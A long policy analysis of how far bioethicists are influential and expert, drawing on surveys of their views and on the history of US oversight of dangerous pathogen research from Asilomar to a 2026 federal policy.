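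Salloch's case is more persuasive because she works at an institute of medical ethics and was arguing against a larger role for committees on which people like her sit. Resnik had reached much the same view in 2010. He thought dual-use review would distract IRBs from protecting subjects, and he recommended separate dual-use or biosafety committees, with legislators and officials deciding the broader questions. Neither had much data. Salloch found only anecdotal evidence of how German committees were handling the new work, so her argument is based on who the members are rather than on a record of mistakes.

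The obvious reply is to change the membership. A national commission could include virologists, ethicists and security officials with access to secret information, and it would depend less on any one university than a local committee does. Its ethicists could ask who would suffer from a terrorist attack, or whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, without having to estimate the chance of an attack. Security officials have their own biases, and might withhold useful results because nobody blames them for a vaccine that arrives late. Ethicists can also contribute arguments like those of the philosopher Evans, whom Salloch cites. He argued that scientific freedom weighs little against mass casualties, and that scientists can often confirm a result without full access to its dangerous details.

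Salloch wanted both law and self-regulation. Universities would teach biosecurity and advise scientists worried about their own projects, while legal regulation would cover high-risk work. Legal regulation can restrict harmless research and threaten academic freedom. But a scientist who sees no danger in a project will not ask for advice about it, so voluntary review would miss that scientist.

### Legitimation and influence

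A committee with the right members and a wide enough remit could still serve mainly to reassure the public. The sociologist John H. Evans made a version of this charge in *Playing God?* (2002), his history of the debate over human genetic engineering. In the 1960s, theologians and others argued about ends, including whether humans should redesign their own species at all. As Evans tells it, the decisions then moved to government advisory commissions, which needed reasons that officials could apply consistently and defend to people of any religion. Principles such as autonomy and beneficence met this need, and bioethicists knew how to apply them. The debate narrowed to means, such as whether a technique was safe and whether the patient had consented.

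The review of gene therapy in the 1980s fits this account well. The seven questions that NIH's committee asked researchers were about how to run a trial, not whether anyone should alter human genes. The committee could improve every detail of a trial and, by approving it, help settle the larger question without debating it. An ethics body can therefore change how people carry out a project while also legitimizing it, which makes the project harder to challenge.

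A defender of bioethics could answer that people with different religions could not agree on anything without narrow principles. George W. Bush's council on bioethics debated at length which ends are worth pursuing, but it did not persuade Congress.

In AI, people usually call the charge "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid regulation. Mittelstadt reports that critics see many industry initiatives as attempts to delay regulation, and he finds this hard to dismiss. He adds that when companies promise to regulate themselves, they give policy-makers a reason not to pass laws. Yilma expects principles to have little influence on technology if companies alone decide whether to follow them.

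In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to military uses of AI. They say a written record of "due consideration" can substitute for changing a decision, because everyone involved feels they have done their duty. They want institutions to have a legally protected veto over the transfer and deployment of research, with defined triggers and a right of appeal.

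In their paper's simple mathematical model, the share of harm that ethics review prevents is the amount of documentation multiplied by the enforceability of responsibility and by the restraint that organisations show. With the paper's default values, six organisations in the chain and no veto, enforceability is about 13 per cent and restraint is 15 per cent. Ethics review then prevents only about 2 per cent of the harm, even with perfect documentation. Sahoo and colleagues assume that a veto raises enforceability to 100 per cent, so the model illustrates their argument but is not evidence for it.

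A veto is an imperfect sign of influence. IRBs can veto a study, but they usually see it only after it has been funded. The National Commission that wrote the Belmont Report shaped federal rules without having a veto.

Better evidence would show what decision-makers would have done without the ethicists. A researcher could compare a plan before and after ethics review and ask how much the sponsor gave up, since cancelling an experiment is a much larger concession than adding a paragraph to a consent form. The researcher could also check whether the review came before the sponsor committed the money, and what the sponsor did when reviewers rejected a plan. The number of refusals alone could mislead, because a strict body may rarely refuse anything if scientists stop sending it bad proposals. Signs that an ethics body was being used to legitimate decisions would include ministers or companies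 citing it as a reason against legislation, or replacing members who object.

On this evidence, the National Commission had real influence, since the FDA and the health department both changed their plans when it objected. The German case is mixed. The scientific organisations offered ethics committees where the Ethics Council wanted a law, as someone worried about ethics washing would predict, but the council did not endorse self-regulation as sufficient. In Europe, AI principles came before the AI Act, but that alone does not show that they shaped it. Yilma says it is unclear how far the principles published by civil society groups have influenced legislation. Researchers could find out more by comparing those documents with successive drafts of the Act and asking the officials who wrote it where each provision came from.

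## What bioethicists believe and what expertise they have

An influential ethics body can still give bad advice. Before giving bioethicists more say over biosecurity or AI, a government would want to know what they believe and whether their training makes them better than other people at any part of this work. Two surveys give a fair picture of their beliefs. The dispute over whether they have expertise is mostly philosophical, though the surveys are relevant to it too.

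### Who answered the American survey

Leah Pierson, Sophie Gibert and five colleagues ran the Views in Bioethics Survey (VIBeS) and published the first results in *Bioethicists Today* (2024). They contacted 1,713 people who had either presented at the 2021 or 2022 conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main professional society, or belonged to an American training programme in bioethics. Of these, 824 (48 per cent) replied. Writing as the society's president in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, Schonfeld (2024) puts the number of respondents in the published analysis at 515, which would be 30 per cent of the people contacted.

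According to Pierson and Gibert, 63 per cent of the respondents had a PhD, 38 per cent a master's degree, 25 per cent a medical or nursing degree and 12 per cent a law degree. Many had more than one. Eighty-seven per cent were liberal and 4 per cent conservative, whereas about a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal. Nearly two-thirds had a parent with an advanced degree. According to a passage from the paper quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, nearly 80 per cent identified as white alone, compared with 64 per cent of American adults.

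The surveyed bioethicists are mostly academics. Bernard Lo, in *Does It Matter That Surveyed Bioethicists Are Not Similar to Patients in Clinical Ethics Consultations* (2024), points out that the survey's criteria excluded most of the people who advise on ethics in American hospitals. Many of those people work for Catholic, evangelical, Jewish or Muslim institutions, so Lo expects that the survey understates strong opposition to abortion and assisted dying. Schonfeld thinks hospital ethicists' views may or may not be closer to the public's than academics' views are, since hardly anyone has studied them. One exception is *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of 133 clinical ethicists. Thirty were physicians, and only eight of the physicians had a degree focused on bioethics.

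The skew toward academics is a serious problem for anyone studying what happens in patient care. It matters less for this report, because a government seeking advice on engineered viruses would probably consult an academic.

### What they believe

In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare the American results with those of their own survey. They contacted people whose articles appeared online in nine bioethics journals in 2021, as well as the editors and board members of those journals and ten others. The 200 scholars who replied, probably including some from outside the United States, rated their agreement with 60 statements on a five-point scale.

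For the American public's views, the table uses figures from Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*.

| View | American bioethicists | Räsänen and colleagues' scholars | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion is permissible | 87% | 77.5% | 7% always acceptable, 24% in most cases |
| Doctors may help patients to die | 59% | 73.5% (active euthanasia) | about half |
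| Paying for organs is permissible | 15% | no figure | about half |

The gap over abortion is partly due to wording. The survey asked bioethicists whether abortion is permissible, while the public could choose between several degrees of acceptance. Someone who accepts abortion in a few circumstances might have said yes to the bioethicists' question but fall outside the 31 per cent. The gap over organs is harder to dismiss. Payment might increase the supply of kidneys, so critics who find the field too cautious can fairly cite this result.

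Bioethicists also tended to say that preventing a death is equally important at any age, while the public would give ventilators or vaccines to younger patients first. Some respondents may have picked "equally important" because they couldn't decide between a baby, a ten-year-old and a young adult.

In both surveys, scholars agreed most firmly that patients may refuse treatment. The strongest consensus in the American survey was that a clinician may not force life-saving care on a competent adult who has refused it. Räsänen and colleagues found that 95 per cent of their respondents thought patients should be free to refuse beneficial treatment. Most also supported universal healthcare in the United States (83 per cent) and opposed the death penalty (85.5 per cent). American liberals tend to hold both views, and neither requires training in bioethics.

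### Research ethics and pandemic viruses

*Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research* reports the same 824 people's views on research. The questions covered challenge trials, studies without explicit consent, payment to participants and the publication of high-risk findings. Respondents were divided over whether researchers in a poor country may give participants only the care that is normal there, and over restrictions on pregnant adults who want to join studies. Answers varied with discipline, gender and broader moral views, but respondents broadly opposed publishing instructions for creating viruses that could cause a pandemic.

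This opposition is mildly reassuring. Scientists and ethicists both tend to favour openness, but the answer suggests that most bioethicists would set it aside when the danger is great enough.

Opposing the publication of a recipe for a pandemic is poor evidence of good judgement about biosecurity, because most people with no training would probably oppose it too. An editor is more likely to receive a paper about how a virus binds to human cells, with methods that might help someone make the virus more dangerous. The editor has to work out how much the paper adds to what is already public, who could follow the methods, and whether the findings would still be useful without the dangerous details. Opposing publication also doesn't settle whether anyone should have funded the experiment. A better test would give bioethicists, virologists and security specialists the same difficult papers and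 compare what each group would withhold, and why.

### What the surveys left out

Räsänen and colleagues list the themes of the first American paper as clinical, public health, research, reproductive, disability and animal ethics, and those of their own survey as reproduction, the treatment of patients, research, human enhancement, public policy, sexuality and gender, and death. Neither list includes AI or catastrophic risk, and the closest question is the one about publishing virus instructions. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless introduced the American results by saying that bioethicists work on subjects ranging from end-of-life care to the impacts of AI.

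Schonfeld thought Pierson and colleagues should have asked about health disparities and structural racism. Those are reasonable priorities for a field that works mostly in hospitals, but they suggest that an official can't assume a bioethicist has thought much about engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control.

Surveys of specialists in catastrophic risk are also limited. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes a survey of 80 experts on existential risk, 12 of whom were graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. After revising their answers, the students put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100 at 0.8 per cent and the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 per cent. These estimates are inconsistent, because extinction would be a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than one.

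### What an ethicist could know better than other people

Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, reports two explanations from Pierson for the gap between bioethicists' views and the public's. Years of reading and thinking may have changed bioethicists' minds, or the field may attract people who already held those views. Their conclusions might deserve some extra weight if study changed their minds, but if the field attracts people who already agree, the 87 per cent support for abortion reflects who joins it.

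A survey that questions each person once can't separate these explanations, but the figures on religion suggest that recruitment plays a part. In Räsänen and colleagues' sample, 60.5 per cent of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10 per cent of atheists. If the sample had contained equal numbers of each, about 35 per cent would have disagreed, rather than the actual 20.5 per cent. The split was wider on active euthanasia, with 75 per cent of theists and 3.7 per cent of atheists disagreeing that it is permissible. Few people can have become atheists by studying bioethics, so the size of the majority on abortion depends partly on who joined the field, though either side could still be right.

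Mary Warnock denied that moral experts exist. Her claim is easier to accept if it is only about moral conclusions. Ethicists could still be better than other people at the steps that lead to a conclusion.

Bioethicists should be good at drawing distinctions. Someone who has spent years studying consent is likely to notice when a committee calls an experiment "safe" but means only that the technicians are safe, or treats a worker's agreement to a risk as if the neighbours had agreed too.

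Bioethicists can also check whether people's judgments are consistent. Respondents to the American survey were asked how many chimpanzee deaths, up to a maximum of 1,000, would be acceptable to prevent one expected human death, and the median answer was 14. An ethicist can ask someone who gave that answer whether she would also accept 14,000 chimpanzee deaths to prevent a thousand expected human deaths. Similarly, suppose a funder approves an experiment with a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an outbreak but rejects another with similar benefits and a one-in-a-million chance. There may be a good reason, such as a treatment for the first virus. An ethicist can ask for the reason without knowing virology, though the funder may need a virologist to answer.

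Finally, some ethicists know the relevant precedents. Someone who remembers that drug companies stopped doing research in prisons rather than meet the National Commission's terms would ask what AI companies will do if one country attaches expensive conditions to their research. A historian or a lawyer could know this history too.

Bioethicists have less authority when they make factual predictions. Persad complained on Pierson and Gibert's podcast that his colleagues often oppose policies, such as challenge trials, because they could damage public trust, without any survey to show that they would. Elsey, Manheim and colleagues surveyed the American public and research staff for *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* (2024), and found high support for such trials in principle. The public cared most about how large the risk was and whether volunteers understood it, and favoured paying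 more for riskier studies. These results are better evidence than an untested prediction, though trust could still fall if a volunteer died.

### Why disagreement counts against deference

Gregg, a political theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants policymakers to defer to experts on ethical matters as well as scientific ones. But if 59 per cent of bioethicists think assisted dying is permissible, the advice a policymaker gets on it depends on which bioethicist she asks. By asking ten, she could learn roughly how the field divides, but not which side is right.

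Evidence can show over time which scientists make reliable estimates, but nothing similar exists for moral conclusions. A person cannot build up a record of correct predictions about whether assisted dying is wrong. This weakens a defender's reply that scientists disagree too. Lipsitch and Fouchier were many orders of magnitude apart on the risk of a laboratory pandemic, and nobody concluded that governments should stop consulting scientists, but accident records, inspections and experiments could narrow that disagreement.

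Deference to bioethicists is more reasonable where nearly all of them agree, especially if the agreement crosses religious and political lines. In a sample that included both theists and atheists, 95 per cent would let patients refuse treatment, so that result deserves more weight than the majority view on abortion. No comparable result exists for AI or for funding pathogen research.

Officials can also use ethical advice without deferring to it. If an ethicist points out that a committee has counted a benefit twice, the committee can check for itself. That is a good reason to ask advisers for written arguments instead of a vote. Some ASBH members want the society to turn majority views into official positions, but Schonfeld objects that dissenters would then lose their equal standing.

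### Whether advisers should mirror the public

Gregg argues that bioethicists should not try to match public opinion because they have special training, can be more objective, rely on evidence and think about the long term, and know how to balance competing values. He thinks agreement between experts and the public is good only when the public has first learned the facts and heard the arguments. He still wants public participation, partly because people know things about their own lives that experts miss.

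Gregg's claim that bioethicists think further ahead than other people would matter a great deal for catastrophic risk if it were true, but he cites no study that compares the two groups on this or on objectivity. He also sees it as a point in their favour that they may push society towards "progressive stances" on abortion and organ donation. A conservative reader would take that as a reason to trust them less. *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine, 2024) treats the difference between bioethicists and the public as a gap to close.

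How closely bioethicists' views should match the public's depends on what the bioethicists are asked to do. Selgelid's view that policy should reflect the public's attitudes to risk seems right when the question is how much danger a society should accept. A poll, a legislature or a panel of randomly chosen citizens is a better guide to that than 824 academics. Matching the public matters less when the task is to check an argument. Persad noted that about 10 per cent of Americans tell pollsters the earth is flat, and nobody thinks a scientific panel should include flat-earthers in that proportion. Largent saw little harm in the gap between bioethicists' views and the public's when bioethicists write for each other, but more when they shape policy or advise families in hospitals.

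But political uniformity could make bioethicists worse at spotting hidden value judgements, which they are supposed to be good at, because judgements are harder to notice when everyone in the room shares them. An official could reduce this problem by choosing ethicists who disagree with each other about religion, politics and how much risk is tolerable. Whether a more varied panel gives better advice is an empirical question, so Persad's caution applies here too.

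### Which tasks suit them

*Policymakers' engagement with ethicists to improve public health in the United States* reports a survey whose designers had to explain to officials what bioethicists do, because some might never have thought about them. The description, which bioethicists from law, philosophy and medicine had checked, presents bioethicists as advisers on "value tradeoffs", not as a source of risk estimates. The evidence supports roughly that role, so bioethicists are most useful alongside other specialists.

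The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* came from a task force that combined experts in ethics, virology, epidemiology, biosafety, biosecurity and genetic engineering. The Bulletin also acknowledges that the public health benefits of such research depend on disputed technical details. An ethicist who cannot judge those details has to rely on other people's assessment of the benefits when weighing them against the risks.

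Suppose a journal receives a paper that shows how to make an animal virus spread between people. A virologist has to say whether the method would work and how much skill it takes. A biosafety expert can judge whether someone repeating the work is likely to have an accident. A security specialist should know which groups might want to use the method and whether they could get the materials. If the editor plans to cut the most dangerous steps, someone who tests AI models for hazardous abilities should check whether a model could supply them.

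The ethicist can then ask how large a benefit would justify the remaining risk, who would receive the full version, and whether the journal is treating the authors fairly. If the specialists agree that the paper adds nothing to what is already public, the ethicist has little left to decide.

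## Bioethicists in the oversight of dangerous pathogen research

American scientists and officials have argued since the 1970s about which experiments on microbes are too dangerous to do, fund or publish. Ethicists mostly joined these arguments late and in small numbers. They seemed to gain some influence in 2017, when the federal government began requiring that the riskiest projects be "ethically justifiable" to receive funding. The policy that replaced this rule in July 2026 drops that requirement but keeps a place for ethics on a new review body.

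### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the work could resume. Nearly all were scientists. The few lawyers included Alexander Capron, who later directed the staff of the President's Commission on bioethics.

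David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they were not there to discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people, which left laboratory safety as the subject. The scientists agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger, to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and to keep putting off the most hazardous work. NIH turned this advice into its 1976 guidelines.

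The narrow agenda probably explains why the scientists could agree within four days. But the people with the most to gain from the research had also chosen which of its dangers to discuss. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work but objected that they had imposed and lifted the moratorium on their own. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of ordinary residents to study it. The board let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, so wider participation changed the outcome less than many scientists had feared.

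The Asilomar conference left out human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse. NIH took up human genetic engineering in the 1980s, with an ethicist on its working group, but the government did not address deliberate misuse until after the anthrax letters of 2001.

In February 2025 about 300 people went to Asilomar for a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference there. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy were among the organisers, and the agenda included biological weapons, pathogen research and AI. Participants also discussed mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of natural molecules and which human immune systems might fail to recognise. The meeting produced appeals and essays but no agreed rules like those of 1975. The wider agenda may be the reason, though the 1975 participants also had an easier job because they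 controlled most of the laboratories in question.

The 1976 guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards, not just recombinant DNA. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), officials had first held six regional listening sessions and collected comments online from researchers, biosafety staff and the public.

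### The Fink report and the advisory board

The anthrax letters made people worry that terrorists could learn from published biology. In 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, finished *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which came out as a book in 2004. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine useless or help a microbe spread. The committee wanted existing biosafety committees to do the first review and journals to decide for themselves what to print. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

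The board could give advice but had no power to forbid research. In 2007 it proposed defining "dual-use research of concern" as work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health or security, and it wanted a project's lead scientist to make the first assessment. The same year, the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid compared several ways of controlling such research, from leaving decisions to individual scientists to leaving them to the government. They favoured options in between, including an independent authority with power over the riskiest work, which the US government did not create.

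The Fink committee's list had much more influence on policy than the philosophers' proposal. The board revised it, officials put a version into a federal policy in 2012, and the 2026 policy has nearly the same seven items. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* also traces most of the current categories to the Fink report. The main additions are work that makes a population more susceptible to a disease and work that brings back an eradicated or extinct agent. Officials can use such a list to identify projects to review, but it doesn't determine which ones they should refuse, the question on which ethicists had the most to offer.

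### The synthetic biology report

A bioethics body led the government's work only once. In May 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his team had put a laboratory-made genome into a bacterium, which then reproduced. President Obama gave his bioethics commission six months to advise him. The political philosopher Amy Gutmann chaired the commission, which held public meetings and reported that December.

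The commission set out five principles: public beneficence, responsible stewardship, intellectual freedom and responsibility, democratic deliberation, and justice and fairness. Responsible stewardship meant acting for people who cannot speak for themselves, including future generations. The commission combined it with "prudent vigilance", which meant regularly reassessing the risks as the science develops. In its 18 recommendations, the commission asked agencies to coordinate better, keep assessing safety and security, and study the risks before anyone released synthetic organisms into the environment. It saw no need for a moratorium or a new agency.

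More than 50 environmental and public-interest groups condemned the report and demanded a moratorium because they thought the commission had left an industry to regulate itself. The commission could answer that the synthetic bacterium was not dangerous and that nobody could yet make a complex organism from scratch. Still, it gave researchers nearly everything they wanted, which suggests that ethicists are not always more cautious than scientists. The report led to no major regulation, but two of its principles appeared in pathogen policy several years later.

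### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread through the air between mammals. Neither project had started with the kind of security review the Fink committee wanted, so the government did not ask the NSABB for advice until the experiments were finished and the papers submitted.

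That autumn the board voted unanimously that the journals should print the conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work. It hoped that health officials and researchers with a good reason could get the full papers privately. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year.

The compromise failed partly for legal reasons. Nobody had a working system for deciding who could see the full papers, and American officials doubted that export controls and freedom-of-information law would allow one. In February a meeting of 22 people at the World Health Organization, many of them flu researchers, favoured eventual publication in full. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and Fouchier clarified that his ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. On 30 March 2012 the NSABB voted unanimously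 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the NSABB who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the agenda and the speakers to get the result they wanted. His complaint resembles Eyal and colleagues' objection that people with an interest in the research have too much say over it, though he made it without drawing on bioethics. The NSABB could only advise, but the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*, so an export official could have delayed publication.

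The case shows why ethical review should begin before publication. By then the laboratory has already run the risk of an accident, several people have seen the results, and censorship is the only tool left. The government soon moved to start review earlier. On 29 March, the day before the votes, it published a policy requiring agencies to check research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins for dual-use concerns. In February 2013 HHS added seven conditions for funding H5N1 work like Fouchier's. Among other things, the virus had to be one that could arise naturally, the question had to matter greatly for public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. Officials wrote these conditions more than three years before Selgelid finished his analysis for NIH.

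### The gain-of-function review

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to claim that the best laboratories do not make mistakes. In July a group of scientists and others, including Lipsitch, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. Some virologists formed a group to defend the work.

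On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. According to Reason (2025), critics have long complained that neither the pause nor later policies really restricted the most dangerous experiments.

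In the review that accompanied the pause, the NSABB made recommendations, the National Academies held two public meetings, a consulting firm called Gryphon Scientific estimated risks and benefits, and Selgelid analysed the ethics. Commissioning a philosopher was new for this kind of policy. But the government had him write a paper separate from the far larger technical study, and so treated ethics as an addition to the risk assessment rather than part of it.

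Gryphon's report, which was about 1,000 pages long, mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It did not try to estimate the absolute likelihood of a pandemic, because there was too little reliable information about how often people in laboratories make mistakes. It concluded that only some kinds of experiment would raise the danger much. The comparisons were useful for ranking projects but much less useful for deciding whether to allow the most dangerous ones, because a reviewer who knows that a virus is ten times as dangerous as its natural relative still needs to know how dangerous the relative is.

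The NSABB's members were mainly scientists and biosafety or security specialists, but they included Susan Wolf, a law professor who works on bioethics. In its May 2016 report, the board concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. It used the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small group of projects that could be expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review these projects before anyone funded them, and it listed eight conditions they should meet. The board also said that some studies should not be done because their benefits cannot justify the risks, which was a firmer position than some virologists wanted.

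In January 2017 the White House told agencies how to set up such reviews, and in December HHS adopted its framework and NIH lifted the pause. The framework kept the board's last condition, that the research be ethically justifiable. It named six values for reviewers to consider: non-maleficence, beneficence, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship.

### Which ideas reached the policy

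The table sets Selgelid's eight criteria, and two conditions that he did not propose, beside the federal rules that came before and after them.

| Idea | 2013 H5N1 conditions | Selgelid (2016) | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the question | High importance for public health | Yes, as a matter of degree | Science must be sound | No test |
| Benefits justify risks | No separate test | Yes | Yes | Assessment required |
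| No safer way to answer the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No test |
| Risks are manageable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plan required |
| Fair sharing of risks and benefits | No | Yes | "Justice" listed as a value | No |
| Fit with the public's values | No | Yes | No | No |
| Quality of the evidence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Acceptance by other countries | No | Yes | No | No |
| Natural or credible pandemic threat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
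| Ethically justifiable | No | Not a separate test | Yes | No |

Selgelid seems to have had less influence on the 2017 framework than its similarities to his paper suggest. Both include safer alternatives and manageable risks among their criteria, but HHS had already required these in 2013. Both also hold that benefits must justify risks, but the government had asked for a risk-benefit study before Selgelid wrote his paper. His most distinctive ideas, about public values, the quality of evidence and other countries, did not become conditions for funding. The NSABB did recommend more public involvement and international cooperation, so some of these ideas survived as advice about the oversight system as a whole.

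The framework also replaced Selgelid's criteria, which were matters of degree that could offset one another, with conditions that a project had to meet. Conditions are easier to enforce, and they mean that an experiment's scientific interest can't make up for a bad safety record. But nearly all the conditions still depend on a judgement of degree, such as whether the risks are "justified", which the framework leaves to the reviewers.

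Even the clause on ethics seems to draw more on older documents than on Selgelid's paper. Four of its six values are familiar from the Belmont Report and from Beauchamp and Childress. Responsible stewardship is one of the 2010 commission's principles, and scientific freedom is close to another. We can't tell from the texts what Selgelid said to the board's members or whether his paper made them more willing to include such a clause. Judging by the written evidence, though, the bioethics tradition influenced the policy more than the bioethicist NIH hired did.

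Nobody explained how to use the six values. Suppose an experiment might help people in rich countries get a vaccine sooner but would expose everyone to a small risk of a pandemic. Beneficence counts in its favour and justice probably counts against it, but the framework has no rule for deciding which should prevail. A reviewer who had already decided that the benefits justified the risks could easily conclude that the experiment was also ethically justifiable.

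### Three projects in five years

By the end of 2022 the HHS panel had reviewed only three projects. It approved the first two, both on influenza, in 2018, and the public learned of the approvals from a report in *Science* the following year. HHS did not name the panel's members or publish its reasoning. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the government was paying for dangerous experiments while keeping the justification secret. HHS said the panel had expertise in ethics, but outsiders could not check whether the ethicist had influenced its decisions.

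The panel reviewed few projects because NIH staff first had to decide that a project met the definition and refer it. They did not refer NIH's grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan because they judged that it fell outside the definition. The ethical condition applied only to projects that had passed this technical screening, so appointing a better philosopher to the panel would not have increased the number it reviewed.

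In early 2023 the NSABB advised the government to widen the definition so that a pathogen no longer had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In May 2024 the U.S. Government issued a combined policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which agencies were to start applying on 6 May 2025. Biosafety officers and compliance managers at a workshop in October 2024 found the policy unclear, too long and hard to put into practice.

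On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. As NIH's *Implementation Update* explains, the order superseded NIH's plans for the 2024 policy, and NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for other such projects until a new policy was ready.

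The new policy was due in September 2025 and came more than ten months late. In the meantime, Laura Kahn, a physician who writes about pandemics, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that NIH officials "have to incorporate bioethics" when they review risky research. The 2017 framework had already tried to do this, so her remark suggests that its ethics clause had made little impression.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

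The White House approved the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes its main change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to a judgement about the consequences of the research.

Under the policy text published by ASPR, a project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven listed outcomes, and if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences". These can include damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and the policy expressly counts information hazards among them. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, an addition Wain-Hobson welcomes.

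Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. Whatever the experiment, they also may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. "Potential" dangerous research is a wider class, which agencies can fund if a review shows that the ban does not cover it. Research falls into this class only if relevant experts would expect the outcome with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

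Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, Nextgov reported. Although that sounds like a rule with no balancing, the policy's opening justifies the ban by comparing benefits with risks, and a footnote to the definition includes an instruction to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harms. If that weighing helps to decide what counts as dangerous, a sufficiently useful experiment might not count. Officials would then be making the same value judgement as before, but earlier, when they apply the definition.

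### Where an ethicist could take part

Suppose a university laboratory wants NIH money to study whether an animal virus could adapt to people. The lead scientist must first decide, and state in writing, whether the work might fall into either class. If it might, the scientist and a local review committee prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If NIH is interested, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, which is banned. A new federal panel, the independent third-party review body, then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, and NIH makes the decision. Once the work starts, the local committee checks it at least once a year. If the work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop and report this within 24 hours.

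The local committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The policy encourages but does not require universities to add residents and members of the biosafety committee, and it doesn't mention ethicists at this stage. Its provision on outside members is weaker than the 1976 rule for biosafety committees.

The word "ethics" appears once in the policy, in the list of fields that the federal panel must cover. The other fields include microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement and national security. HHS's 2017 framework had a similar list, but with "law" in place of law enforcement and national security. The panel will probably still include an ethicist, though officials could read the list as requiring only someone with knowledge of ethics. The policy does not require the panel to find a project ethically justifiable, to ask who bears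 its risks, or to look for a safer way to answer the same research question. The panel must write its own criteria, so it could restore any of these requirements.

In other respects the panel improves on its secretive predecessor. It has to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It can also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said that their work was not dangerous, which addresses the main weakness of the 2017 system. But the term "independent third-party" overstates its independence, because the agencies that fund the research also set up the panel and some of its members will be officials. Its recommendations are also not binding.

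The policy does not mention the NSABB. The NSABB's 2023 report helped shape the 2024 rules, but the new rules give the board no role. The federal panel is now the main place where an ethicist could affect a decision about a particular experiment.

The penalties may matter more than the panel. If a scientist fails to recognise and report dangerous work, both the scientist and the university can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, but nobody is penalised for dropping a harmless project. Critics of IRBs complain about the same incentive, which now applies to virologists when they judge their own ideas. It should prevent some reckless experiments and probably some useful ones.

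### Computational work and AI

The policy treats designing a pathogen differently from making one. If a scientist applies for funding to build a virus that an AI system designed, the ordinary rules apply. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it is used to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

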